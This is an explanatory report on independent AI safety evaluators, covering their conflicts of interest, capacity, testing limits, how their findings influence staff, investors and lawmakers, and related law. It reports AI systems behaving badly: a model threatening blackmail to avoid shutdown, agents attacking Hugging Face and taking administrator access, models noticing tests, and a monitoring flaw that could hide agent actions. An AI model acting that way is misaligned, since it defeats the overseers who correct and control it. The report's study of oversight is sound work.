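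Fathom wants governments to license private verification bodies that would test whether developers meet set safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on the big developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licensed evaluator that did this could lose its licence. Licensing alone would not stop a company from choosing the most lenient licensed body, so it would work best if evaluators were also assigned to companies.

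None of these schemes gives an evaluator a right to enter the building. A company could pay into the pool, accept whoever the board assigned, and still restrict what that evaluator saw.

### Do the nonprofits belong to one side?

Critics say the safety nonprofits are too close to the companies in ways that a ban on fees cannot fix. Bak-Coleman traces the same donors, board members and former employees across AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another evaluator, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many of these groups grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil investors funded a charity that funded the inspectors of oil companies.

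A more specific accusation went viral in September. The writer Kevin Bass alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund METR through charities. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the allegation but had not checked it. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and it later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, a holding that could be worth over $7 billion. It is unproven that money from this stake reaches METR. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the charities Bass named, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to it. METR's published list of donors, which is incomplete, includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the other charity. Moskovitz has said he does not personally benefit from the shares. That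 answers a charge of greed, but a charity that holds shares in a developer still has more to give away when the developer prospers.

METR also has social ties to AI companies. It works in a research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some AI company staff, and it has disclosed that people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Gyges argues that if METR had to be as independent as a financial auditor, it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

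David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. His other worry is that researchers design evaluations to produce frightening headlines. Shared beliefs could push a safety nonprofit in that direction, since people who took the job because they fear AI may read an ambiguous transcript as evidence that a model is scheming, and a donor who shares the fear may reward them for it. Friendship with company staff could push the same evaluator towards leniency. We can't assume that these two biases cancel out, because they may affect different judgements. An evaluator might exaggerate what models in general could do while being too generous about how well a friend's employer controls them.

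METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Others in the field defend evaluators more broadly by arguing that people without ties to AI companies mostly lack the skills. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. This is a good reason to accept some former employees of AI companies as evaluators, but a weaker one for letting someone evaluate a company while negotiating for a job there, since that person could work on another project for a few months.

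An evaluator's findings are better evidence of its credibility than its connections are, and it earns some trust by publishing conclusions that disappoint its own supporters. METR told readers that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research, which would be odd if METR were a front for Anthropic. It also agreed in the same review that the risk was very low, an unlikely finding from a group that simply wanted to spread alarm. Similarly, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that exists because of worries about losing control of AI, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs do not game their tasks for very long-term goals.

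Evaluators who are friends with similar training can all overlook the same thing, and then a second opinion from the same circle adds little. When OpenAI asks METR, Apollo and Transluce to look for misaligned behaviour, it probably gets fewer than three independent opinions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. Pairing an AI specialist with someone from aviation, nuclear safety or computer security would help, because the outsider may question an assumption that everyone in the field shares.

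### Fewer than 50 people

METR received commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, more than 13,000 times METR's new commitments. Yet for now, staffing may limit METR more than money does. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the new commitments come to more than $1.4 million per person, although METR may spend the money over several years.

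METR would need 36 people to send a team as large as the one at Anthropic to each of the six companies behind the White House accord. That would leave fewer than 14 to manage the organisation, investigate accidents and develop new tests. METR is hiring, but recruits from developers add potential conflicts of interest, and others need time to learn how frontier models are built.

Commercial evaluators can grow quickly. Vals AI, a startup that measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding in August. Its growth shows that investors will fund tests of how well a model does its job, but they may be less willing to fund a search for evidence that a customer's model is secretly acting against the customer.

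Short notice wastes some of outside evaluators' capacity. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that developers often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Evaluators then have to keep skilled staff on standby or pull them off other projects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate terms. Embedded teams avoid part of this problem because they are already inside the company when a new model is ready.

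### What the tests cannot yet establish

More staff would not solve the scientific problems. Mallen says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about how a model behaves in settings researchers did not test. A coding agent that never deletes a log in 10,000 trials on one company's software may behave differently with another company's tools or when given a deadline.

Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A product has more sources of variation than a single model, and a group of agents working together has more still. If ten agents share a task, the result may depend on which acts first, what each remembers and how they divide the work, and no team can test every combination.

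Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to study how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

Some of the weaknesses come from researchers' habits and are easier to fix. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and exaggerating their results, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. The institute, which has no obvious interest in making AI look safe, compared these studies to work from the 1970s in which excited researchers overinterpreted anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

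The dispute centred on experiments like one Anthropic's researchers published in 2025. They gave each model access to the emails of a fictional employee who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown. Much of the press coverage failed to mention that the researchers had set out to elicit blackmail. When a model tried a harmless option, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers added a line to the prompt to rule it out. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended the approach as a way to teach people what the risks look like.

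The experiment showed that the model was capable of blackmail and would attempt it in at least one situation, but it could not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Researchers would need a sample of realistic situations to estimate that, and a control condition, such as the same emails without the planned shutdown, to learn what caused the behaviour. An evaluator can make these limits clear by publishing every prompt it tried and the number of attempts that produced nothing alarming.

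## When do findings change what employees, investors and the public do?

An evaluator that cannot give orders has to rely on people who can put pressure on the company. Employees can question their leaders or leave, investors can pay less for the shares, customers can switch to a competitor, and voters can press politicians for new laws. Often they do none of these things, even when the finding is serious and the evaluator is credible.

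### What has to go right

A finding changes what somebody does only if five conditions hold:

- The person hears of it.
- The person understands it.
- The person believes the source.
- The person faces a decision on which the finding bears.
- The person can act at a bearable cost.

METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. A hospital manager who buys software built on OpenAI's models has probably never heard of it. A manager who has may think that "monitoring" means checking whether the servers are running. Even one who understands and believes the finding may be locked into a three-year contract signed last spring. An OpenAI engineer who works on the monitors faces none of these obstacles, but may fear that complaining will end their career.

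A person acts on a finding only if all five conditions hold. If each condition holds for 70% of an audience, independently of the others, only about 17% will act (0.7⁵). Writing clearly enough for everyone to understand would raise that only to 24%. In practice the conditions are correlated, since people who follow AI news are also more likely to understand it. A small share can also be enough if it includes a senator or a chief scientist.

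Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared disclosure schemes ranging from nutrition labels to company accounts. The schemes that worked best put the information where people were already making a choice. The US government's colour-coded terrorism alerts did badly because they told people the danger had risen but not what to do about it. Fung and colleagues also say the company has to notice why people are behaving differently, a step the five conditions leave out. If 500 customers leave a developer after a critical report and its managers blame the price, they will cut the price and leave the safety problem alone.

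### What employees can do

Employees meet most of the conditions better than any other audience. They follow news about their own company, know the technical terms and can compare a finding with what they have seen. Developers can't easily replace them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and it agreed within days. Many of those employees stood to gain from a planned share sale, so the episode shows that staff have power but not that they would use it at their own expense.

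In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. It probably helped that the employees objected to a single contract with an expiry date, which gave managers a definite decision to make.

The staff protests of 2026 had a vaguer target. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The number later approached 1,400. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) reports that Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, an ally of the organisers, guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. But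 signing carried little risk, because Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, and the letter asked the government to act rather than the signatories' employers.

Some employees have gone further and resigned. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February with a warning that "the world is in peril". In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Leaving then made his warning more believable, because he no longer gained from a high valuation, but it also shows that employees can lose money by speaking out.

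Some of Coxon's colleagues spoke up without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". People who stay can question their leaders, change what they work on and talk to evaluators. If everyone who is worried resigns, the company loses the employees most likely to do these things.

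Coxon's warning drew on experience inside the companies and did not depend on an evaluator's report. METR's Hugging Face report did reach insiders, though. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes two reactions at Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder, wrote about the agents' "enlightened self-sacrifice", meaning that some had given up their own chance of passing the test to help the others. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team, argued that Anthropic should behave as if the incident had happened to it. Both reactions were only statements, but Perez could redirect his team's research.

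### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also helped investigate the attack. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

Two of the three fired researchers link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in the exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as hinting at a leak of intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR. According to Korbak, the company gave this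 reason only orally and never specified what Korbak had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

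OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders wrote in an October 9 statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They also alleged a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. The company told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that they had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not published the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

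The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI may have proof that would be improper to publish, and people who have just lost their jobs have reason to leave out facts that count against them. thezvi, like most outside commentators, doubts OpenAI, partly because Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier employee, also claims that the company used a pretext to punish him for warning the board about security. But his case is weak evidence about what these three did.

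Both sides could also be partly right. Someone whose job is to explain confidential systems to outsiders will eventually mention something that a strict reading of the policy forbids. OpenAI would then have an actual violation to cite, whatever its motive. Other employees can't tell whether the person was dismissed for carelessness or for candour, so they have reason to avoid evaluators either way. CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups.

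### Keeping staff willing to talk

In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. A useful rule would name the approved evaluators and the few subjects that are off limits, and promise that nothing else an employee tells those evaluators in good faith counts as a breach. The promise would carry little risk for the company because the evaluators have already signed confidentiality agreements.

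Evaluators could also interview employees at random, so that meeting with them doesn't mark someone as worried. If only worried employees ask for meetings, anyone seen in one can be identified as worried. Suppose that five of a department's 200 employees know that somebody switched off a monitor. An evaluator who privately interviews 60 of the 200, chosen at random, has about an 84% chance of reaching at least one of the five. Their manager could not tell from the interviews which employees knew. Those who know can still keep quiet when interviewed, so random interviews reduce the risk that the problem stays hidden but don't eliminate it.

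A company that dismisses someone who has recently worked with an evaluator could give its reasons in writing to the employee and an outside reviewer, such as a retired judge. The reviewer would see the evidence and publish only whether it supports the dismissal. If OpenAI's case against the three researchers is as strong as the company claims, such a review would have vindicated it without exposing anyone's personnel file.

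The money employees lose by resigning is a harder problem. A company could let people keep unvested shares if they resign over safety, but that would give anyone who wanted to leave an incentive to claim a safety concern. It can at least let them keep their vested shares. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the vested equity of former employees who criticised the company, and OpenAI abandoned the practice soon afterwards. Whistleblower law provides some further protection.

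Evaluators can help by stating in each report how many employees they interviewed, who chose them, and whether any of their contacts lost a job during the assessment. METR declined to comment on the October dismissals, which is understandable because it was negotiating for access to OpenAI at the time. With a standing rule to report such facts, METR would not have to decide each time whether to offend the company.

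### What investors would lose

Investors respond to a finding if it changes what they expect the company to be worth. It could do so in several ways:

- **Sales.** The finding delays a launch or drives away customers.
- **Liability.** The company may have to pay for damage. Senator Josh Hawley put the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" at a hearing described by Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. If Congress made this the rule for AI agents, evidence of weak containment would help investors forecast costs.
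- **Insurance.** An insurer could charge more, or refuse cover until the company repairs its monitoring. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.
- **Share-offering documents.** A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, called an S-1, which has to describe the important risks to investors.

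A finding that triples the estimated risk of a catastrophe can have little effect on a company's valuation. Suppose investors assume that a company worth $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in May, has a 0.1% chance per year of a disaster that destroys it, and a finding convinces them that the chance is 0.3%. The extra expected loss is about $1.9 billion a year, or 0.2% of the company's value, and the shares of large technology companies often move by more than that in a day. If the disaster caused $10 trillion of damage, shareholders would lose no more than their $965 billion. Other people would bear most of the harm, so a well-informed investor could rationally give the risk little weight.

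Investors may even push companies not to delay a model for safety reasons. If a company delays a model that would have earned $3 billion a month, its shareholders lose that money now, while most of the safety benefit goes to others. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* raised the question of how investors eager for profits would react. Platformer had written before Amodei's essay that investors were complaining that talk of a slowdown was a way for the leading companies to capture their regulators.

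There are few documented cases of investors reacting to an evaluator's safety findings. When METR published its Hugging Face report, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, so there was no share price that could show a reaction. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered Google and Meta, which are publicly traded. But a change in either company's share price would have been hard to attribute to the report, because it avoided comparing the two companies and both earn most of their money from advertising.

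Share offerings may provide better evidence. SiliconANGLE reported that after Coxon resigned, the AI investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk of extinction had better appear in its S-1. Anthropic has since filed the document, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Investors would learn little from a general warning that AI could be dangerous, because such filings contain long lists of things that might go wrong. A specific finding is harder to hide in such a list. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it had already discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. An American appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a developer whose agents have escaped from a test environment takes a legal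 risk if it tells investors only that agents might escape.

### Warnings from auditors

Financial auditors have issued a comparable warning for decades. If an auditor has substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for the next year, it adds a going-concern warning to its audit report. *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports* (Menon and Williams, 2010) examined more than 1,000 American companies that received their first such warning between 1995 and 2006. Share prices fell on average when the warning came out. They fell further if the auditor mentioned trouble in raising money, or if the warning put the company in breach of a loan agreement.

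Investors seem to react slowly as well. Kausar, Taffler and Tan found in *The Going-Concern Market Anomaly* (2009) that the shares of American companies lagged comparable investments by about 14% in the year after a first going-concern warning. If investors had understood the warning at once, the whole fall should have come at the start.

It is hard to tell how much investors react to auditors' going concern warnings, because companies often publish bad results at about the same time. Myers, Shipman, Swanquist and Whited (2018) argued in *Measuring the Market Response to Going Concern Modifications* that earlier research had overstated the reaction for this reason. Many investors may have sold because of the losses, and would have done so without the auditor's warning.

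The loan agreements are the most useful part of this research for AI. The contract specifies what happens if the auditor issues a warning, so the lender does not need to study the auditor's reasoning. An insurer could write a similar clause for an AI developer. METR already grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, so a policy might raise the premium if a critical objection stayed open for more than 90 days. The finance department would then have to explain the added expense. The clause would also put pressure on METR, because the company would have a financial reason to dispute a "critical" grade.

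The comparison is limited because a going-concern warning is about bankruptcy, which directly threatens shareholders' money. Shareholders are less concerned by a warning that agents might escape and damage other people's systems, unless somebody can make the company pay for the damage.

### Restaurant grades

The best-known evidence that the public responds to safety information comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving them letter grades for hygiene to display near the entrance. An inspection score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. The grades satisfied all five conditions. Diners saw them while deciding where to eat, could understand them without training, had no particular reason to distrust the inspectors and could walk to the restaurant next door.

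Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that grading restaurants raised revenue by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and lowered it by 1% for those with a C. Inspection scores improved, and hospital admissions for illnesses often caught from food fell by about 20%. For years scholars cited this as proof that simple disclosure can protect public health.

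Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the health effect in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Using more complete data, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same "effect". Their criticism weakens the claim about illness more than the claim that diners noticed the grades.

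Grades can also lose their meaning. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho reported that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A. Inspectors still inspected the restaurants, but diners learned almost nothing from the grades.

### Customers and voters

Letter grades for AI companies would probably influence fewer people than restaurant hygiene grades do, even if evaluators could agree on how to award them. Diners can protect themselves from food poisoning by avoiding a restaurant with a C, but people who stop using a chatbot because its developer monitors internal agents badly are no safer, since a rogue agent could harm former customers as easily as current ones.

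Customers have more reason to care when the product could harm them directly. Transluce tested how several generations of chatbots respond to people in distress, using 690,853 simulated users. Platformer reports that older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explicitly endorsed suicide 2% to 3% of the time, and that current models never did. Platformer credits public concern and lawsuits for the change. That is plausible, but Transluce didn't examine the companies' reasons, and better training methods may also have helped.

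Businesses are a more promising audience than individual users. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its computer systems could suffer if the agent deceives its supervisors. The bank also has staff whose job is to question suppliers, and a contract that comes up for renewal. If an evaluator published a one-page list of a developer's unresolved recommendations, the bank could refuse to renew until the developer had dealt with those that affected the bank's systems. Switching is expensive for a business that has built its software around one model, so this threat would be most credible from a large customer that already uses two.

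Members of the public can also act as voters, and Coxon's resignation shows how unpredictable their attention is. His post had more than 100 million views within days. By Lichtenberg's count, similar posts by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and Sharma had drawn 6.1 million and about 1 million. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was any better than theirs and attributes the difference to the public having since turned against data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's post, 64% of respondents opposed building them rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Voters can do little about superintelligence but can object to a building permit, and people already angry about their electricity bills may have been readier to listen.

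Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. True and false claims can both spread this way, so a hundred million views don't show whether Coxon was right. An evaluator who relies on getting that much attention could also wait a long time for it.

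### From the Hugging Face report to the September pledges

METR's Hugging Face report is the best case for tracing a finding to its consequences, but, as with the restaurant grades, its effect is hard to separate from that of other events. The incident had alarmed people weeks before any outsider reported on it. OpenAI took responsibility on July 21. The next day, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent safety testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). A day later, lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, and six House members proposed compulsory audits by accredited auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The staff letter about pacing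 also dates from July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Did METR's report contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI takes responsibility for the attack | No |
| July 22–23 | Lawmakers call for independent tests, audits and a power to halt models | No |
| Late July | More than 1,000 AI company employees ask for pacing | No |
| August 5 | OpenAI describes the agents' message board at the Black Hat security conference | No |
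| August 26 | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports | |
| September 8–9 | Coxon resigns | No known link |
| September 9 | Senator Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | Yes, his letter cites it |
| September 12 | Amodei and Altman promise access for evaluators | Probably, among other causes |
| September 30 | METR's president testifies to the Senate | Yes, in part |

The report changed what people believed about the attack. The press had described it as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, and Platformer's columnist admitted making this mistake repeatedly. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents had taken part, when people had previously believed it was one or two. OpenAI published its own report the same day, so there would have been some coverage anyway, but OpenAI's report was less vivid.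 Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it contained almost no examples of what the agents had written and left out the prompt they had received.

Most people learned of the findings second-hand. METR summarised them in a series of short posts, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In it she judged that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, a judgement the report does not include. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then drew attention to an episode METR had not been allowed to examine, in which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between July 13 and 19. The public knew very little about what the agents did with that access.

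Hawley's investigation is the clearest consequence. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, his letter to Altman cited "new, disturbing evidence" and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over documents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the letter relied on METR's findings about the scale and coordination of the attack. Hawley also cited METR's admission that the investigators could not query the model behind 95% of the activity. METR had no power to demand more evidence, but its list of what it lacked showed Hawley what to request.

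Hawley went beyond the evidence when he wrote that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. METR had not examined when OpenAI found out, and OpenAI says in its own report that it did not know about the breach of Hugging Face until a week after it happened. OpenAI may still have missed or ignored earlier signs, since it concedes that some could have triggered a faster response.

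The September pledges are harder to attribute. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and his second was the Hugging Face incident (The Tribune, *Must slow the pace down*, 2026). He wrote that the agents had acted as "a fanatically devoted collective" (AFP, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). This resembles METR's finding that agents had sacrificed their own results for the group, although OpenAI had already described the message board in public. In June, before the attack, Anthropic had also called for slowing or suspending development, and Coxon's post appeared only four days before the pledge.

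METR's report probably influenced Amodei's choice of remedy more than his decision to act. Seventeen days before he proposed embedded evaluators, METR showed that outsiders could work in a developer's offices, read more than a thousand confidential transcripts and publish something useful without revealing the company's secrets. Amodei might have made the same proposal without that example, but it would have been easier to dismiss as impractical.

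The investigators also gained direct access to lawmakers. Senator Bernie Sanders invited Cotra to brief senators privately on September 16, along with Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Two weeks later, METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators at Hawley's hearing that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Altman declined to appear. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators supported Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents, but that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The senators apparently believed the findings, but they had no bill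 to vote on.

### Jargon, comforting headlines and late reports

Evaluators can lose readers through the way they write. METR's Hugging Face report is careful and often gripping, but readers have to get through agent names like "V8BIGINT392B" and a discussion of message authentication codes. Cotra's account spread more easily because she began with what had surprised her. An evaluator that publishes only a long report leaves journalists and politicians to summarize it, and they may get it wrong. Evaluators should publish their own summary on the same day and include the main limitation, such as "We did not examine when OpenAI found out."

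Readers can miss a serious criticism when a report's conclusion is reassuring. METR has more than once agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low while objecting to the evidence behind the claim. thezvi summed up one such review in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", and a busy reader will remember the second half. The objection may matter more than the agreement, because weak evidence will not show when the risk stops being low. Evaluators could give two separate verdicts at the top of a report, one on the risk and one on the company's evidence. A summary such as "Low risk, inadequate evidence" would fit in a headline and be much less reassuring.

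Repeated warnings can lose their effect. Sendelbach and Funk (2013) reported in *Alarm Fatigue* that between 72% and 99% of clinical alarms were false, and that hospital staff became desensitised to them. Attention to public warnings about AI has not steadily declined, since Coxon's warning came after several others and drew far more attention. Routine evaluation reports are more likely to lose readers' attention, because most contain no dramatic event. If an evaluator describes every result as alarming, readers will stop distinguishing between them. Evaluators could open each regular report with what has changed since the last one, and say so if nothing has.

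Many reports arrive too late. METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report is dated October 20. METR's November judgement about automated research concerned models as they stood on July 15, almost 16 weeks earlier. By then customers have signed contracts and the company has launched its next model, so even readers who accept the findings have no decision left to make. Evaluators who hurry will make more mistakes, but those already working inside a company could give its board and staff a two-page interim report before a launch decision, publish it on launch day, and release the full report when the analysis is ready.

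## What keeps companies to these promises, and what does the law require?

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators in voluntarily, and either company can end that access. It has little reason to do so while the findings are mild. But if an evaluator discovers something that could delay a launch or support a lawsuit, the company has the strongest incentive to end the access at the point when the public would learn the most from it.

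### How voluntary access shrinks

A company can avoid scrutiny without expelling its evaluators. It can define the next project narrowly, as OpenAI did when it gave METR one training run to study instead of the broad survey METR had proposed. It can take six weeks to approve a login, or let a contract expire and hire a firm that asks fewer questions. Any of these steps may have an innocent explanation, such as an overworked legal department, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the company is being evasive.

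Auditors may feel pressure even if a company does nothing. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Binding a company without a new law

A contract with a fixed term and a notice period would make a sudden exit harder, but it could be difficult to enforce. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so it would have trouble proving that a broken contract had cost it money. Courts are also reluctant to order unwilling parties to keep working together. The contract could instead fix the damages in advance. For example, a company might sign for three years and deposit $10 million with a bank. If the company ended access early without good cause, the bank would pass the money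 to a fund for other evaluators. The sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, because American courts refuse to enforce damages clauses that are merely penalties.

Published terms cost less and let employees and journalists notice a breach. An evaluator could also publish a short note every quarter, on dates agreed in advance, saying whether its access has changed. If a note did not appear, readers would know something was wrong even if the evaluator could not explain it.

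The board of directors could allow only its independent members to end an evaluator's access, and require them to publish their reasons. The executives responsible for the next launch could then not end that access quietly. But a board can repeal its own rule, and it depends on those same executives for most of its information.

Breaking a public promise may also count as deceiving the customers or investors who relied on it. Such cases are hard to win, since the company can reply that it was sincere at the time and circumstances changed. A statement about the present is easier to disprove. If a company states on its website or in a share-offering document that six METR employees have access to its internal systems, the statement becomes false on the day the access ends.

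Developers in California have a stronger way to bind themselves. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and makes them liable for breaking it. If Anthropic wrote METR's access into its framework, ending that access would be a violation. Anthropic could amend the framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

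### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment.
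2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

The outside evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a lower standard than being good enough. A company that intends to monitor a tenth of its agents, and does so, meets that standard. The accord doesn't specify how the company chooses the evaluator or what the evaluator may see. The reports go to the board, and nobody has to publish them.

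The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. The signatories said they were committed to the controls whether or not the law required them, and a regulator could quote this against a company that never hired an evaluator. They also conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

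### State and European law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties are to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires developers to give outside evaluators access. Under SB 53, a developer that uses no outside evaluators only has to disclose this.

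Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

California has since begun to regulate the auditors. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, the state will designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not expressly require developers to hire one. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This gives companies a reason to buy an audit, but also to prefer a lenient auditor.

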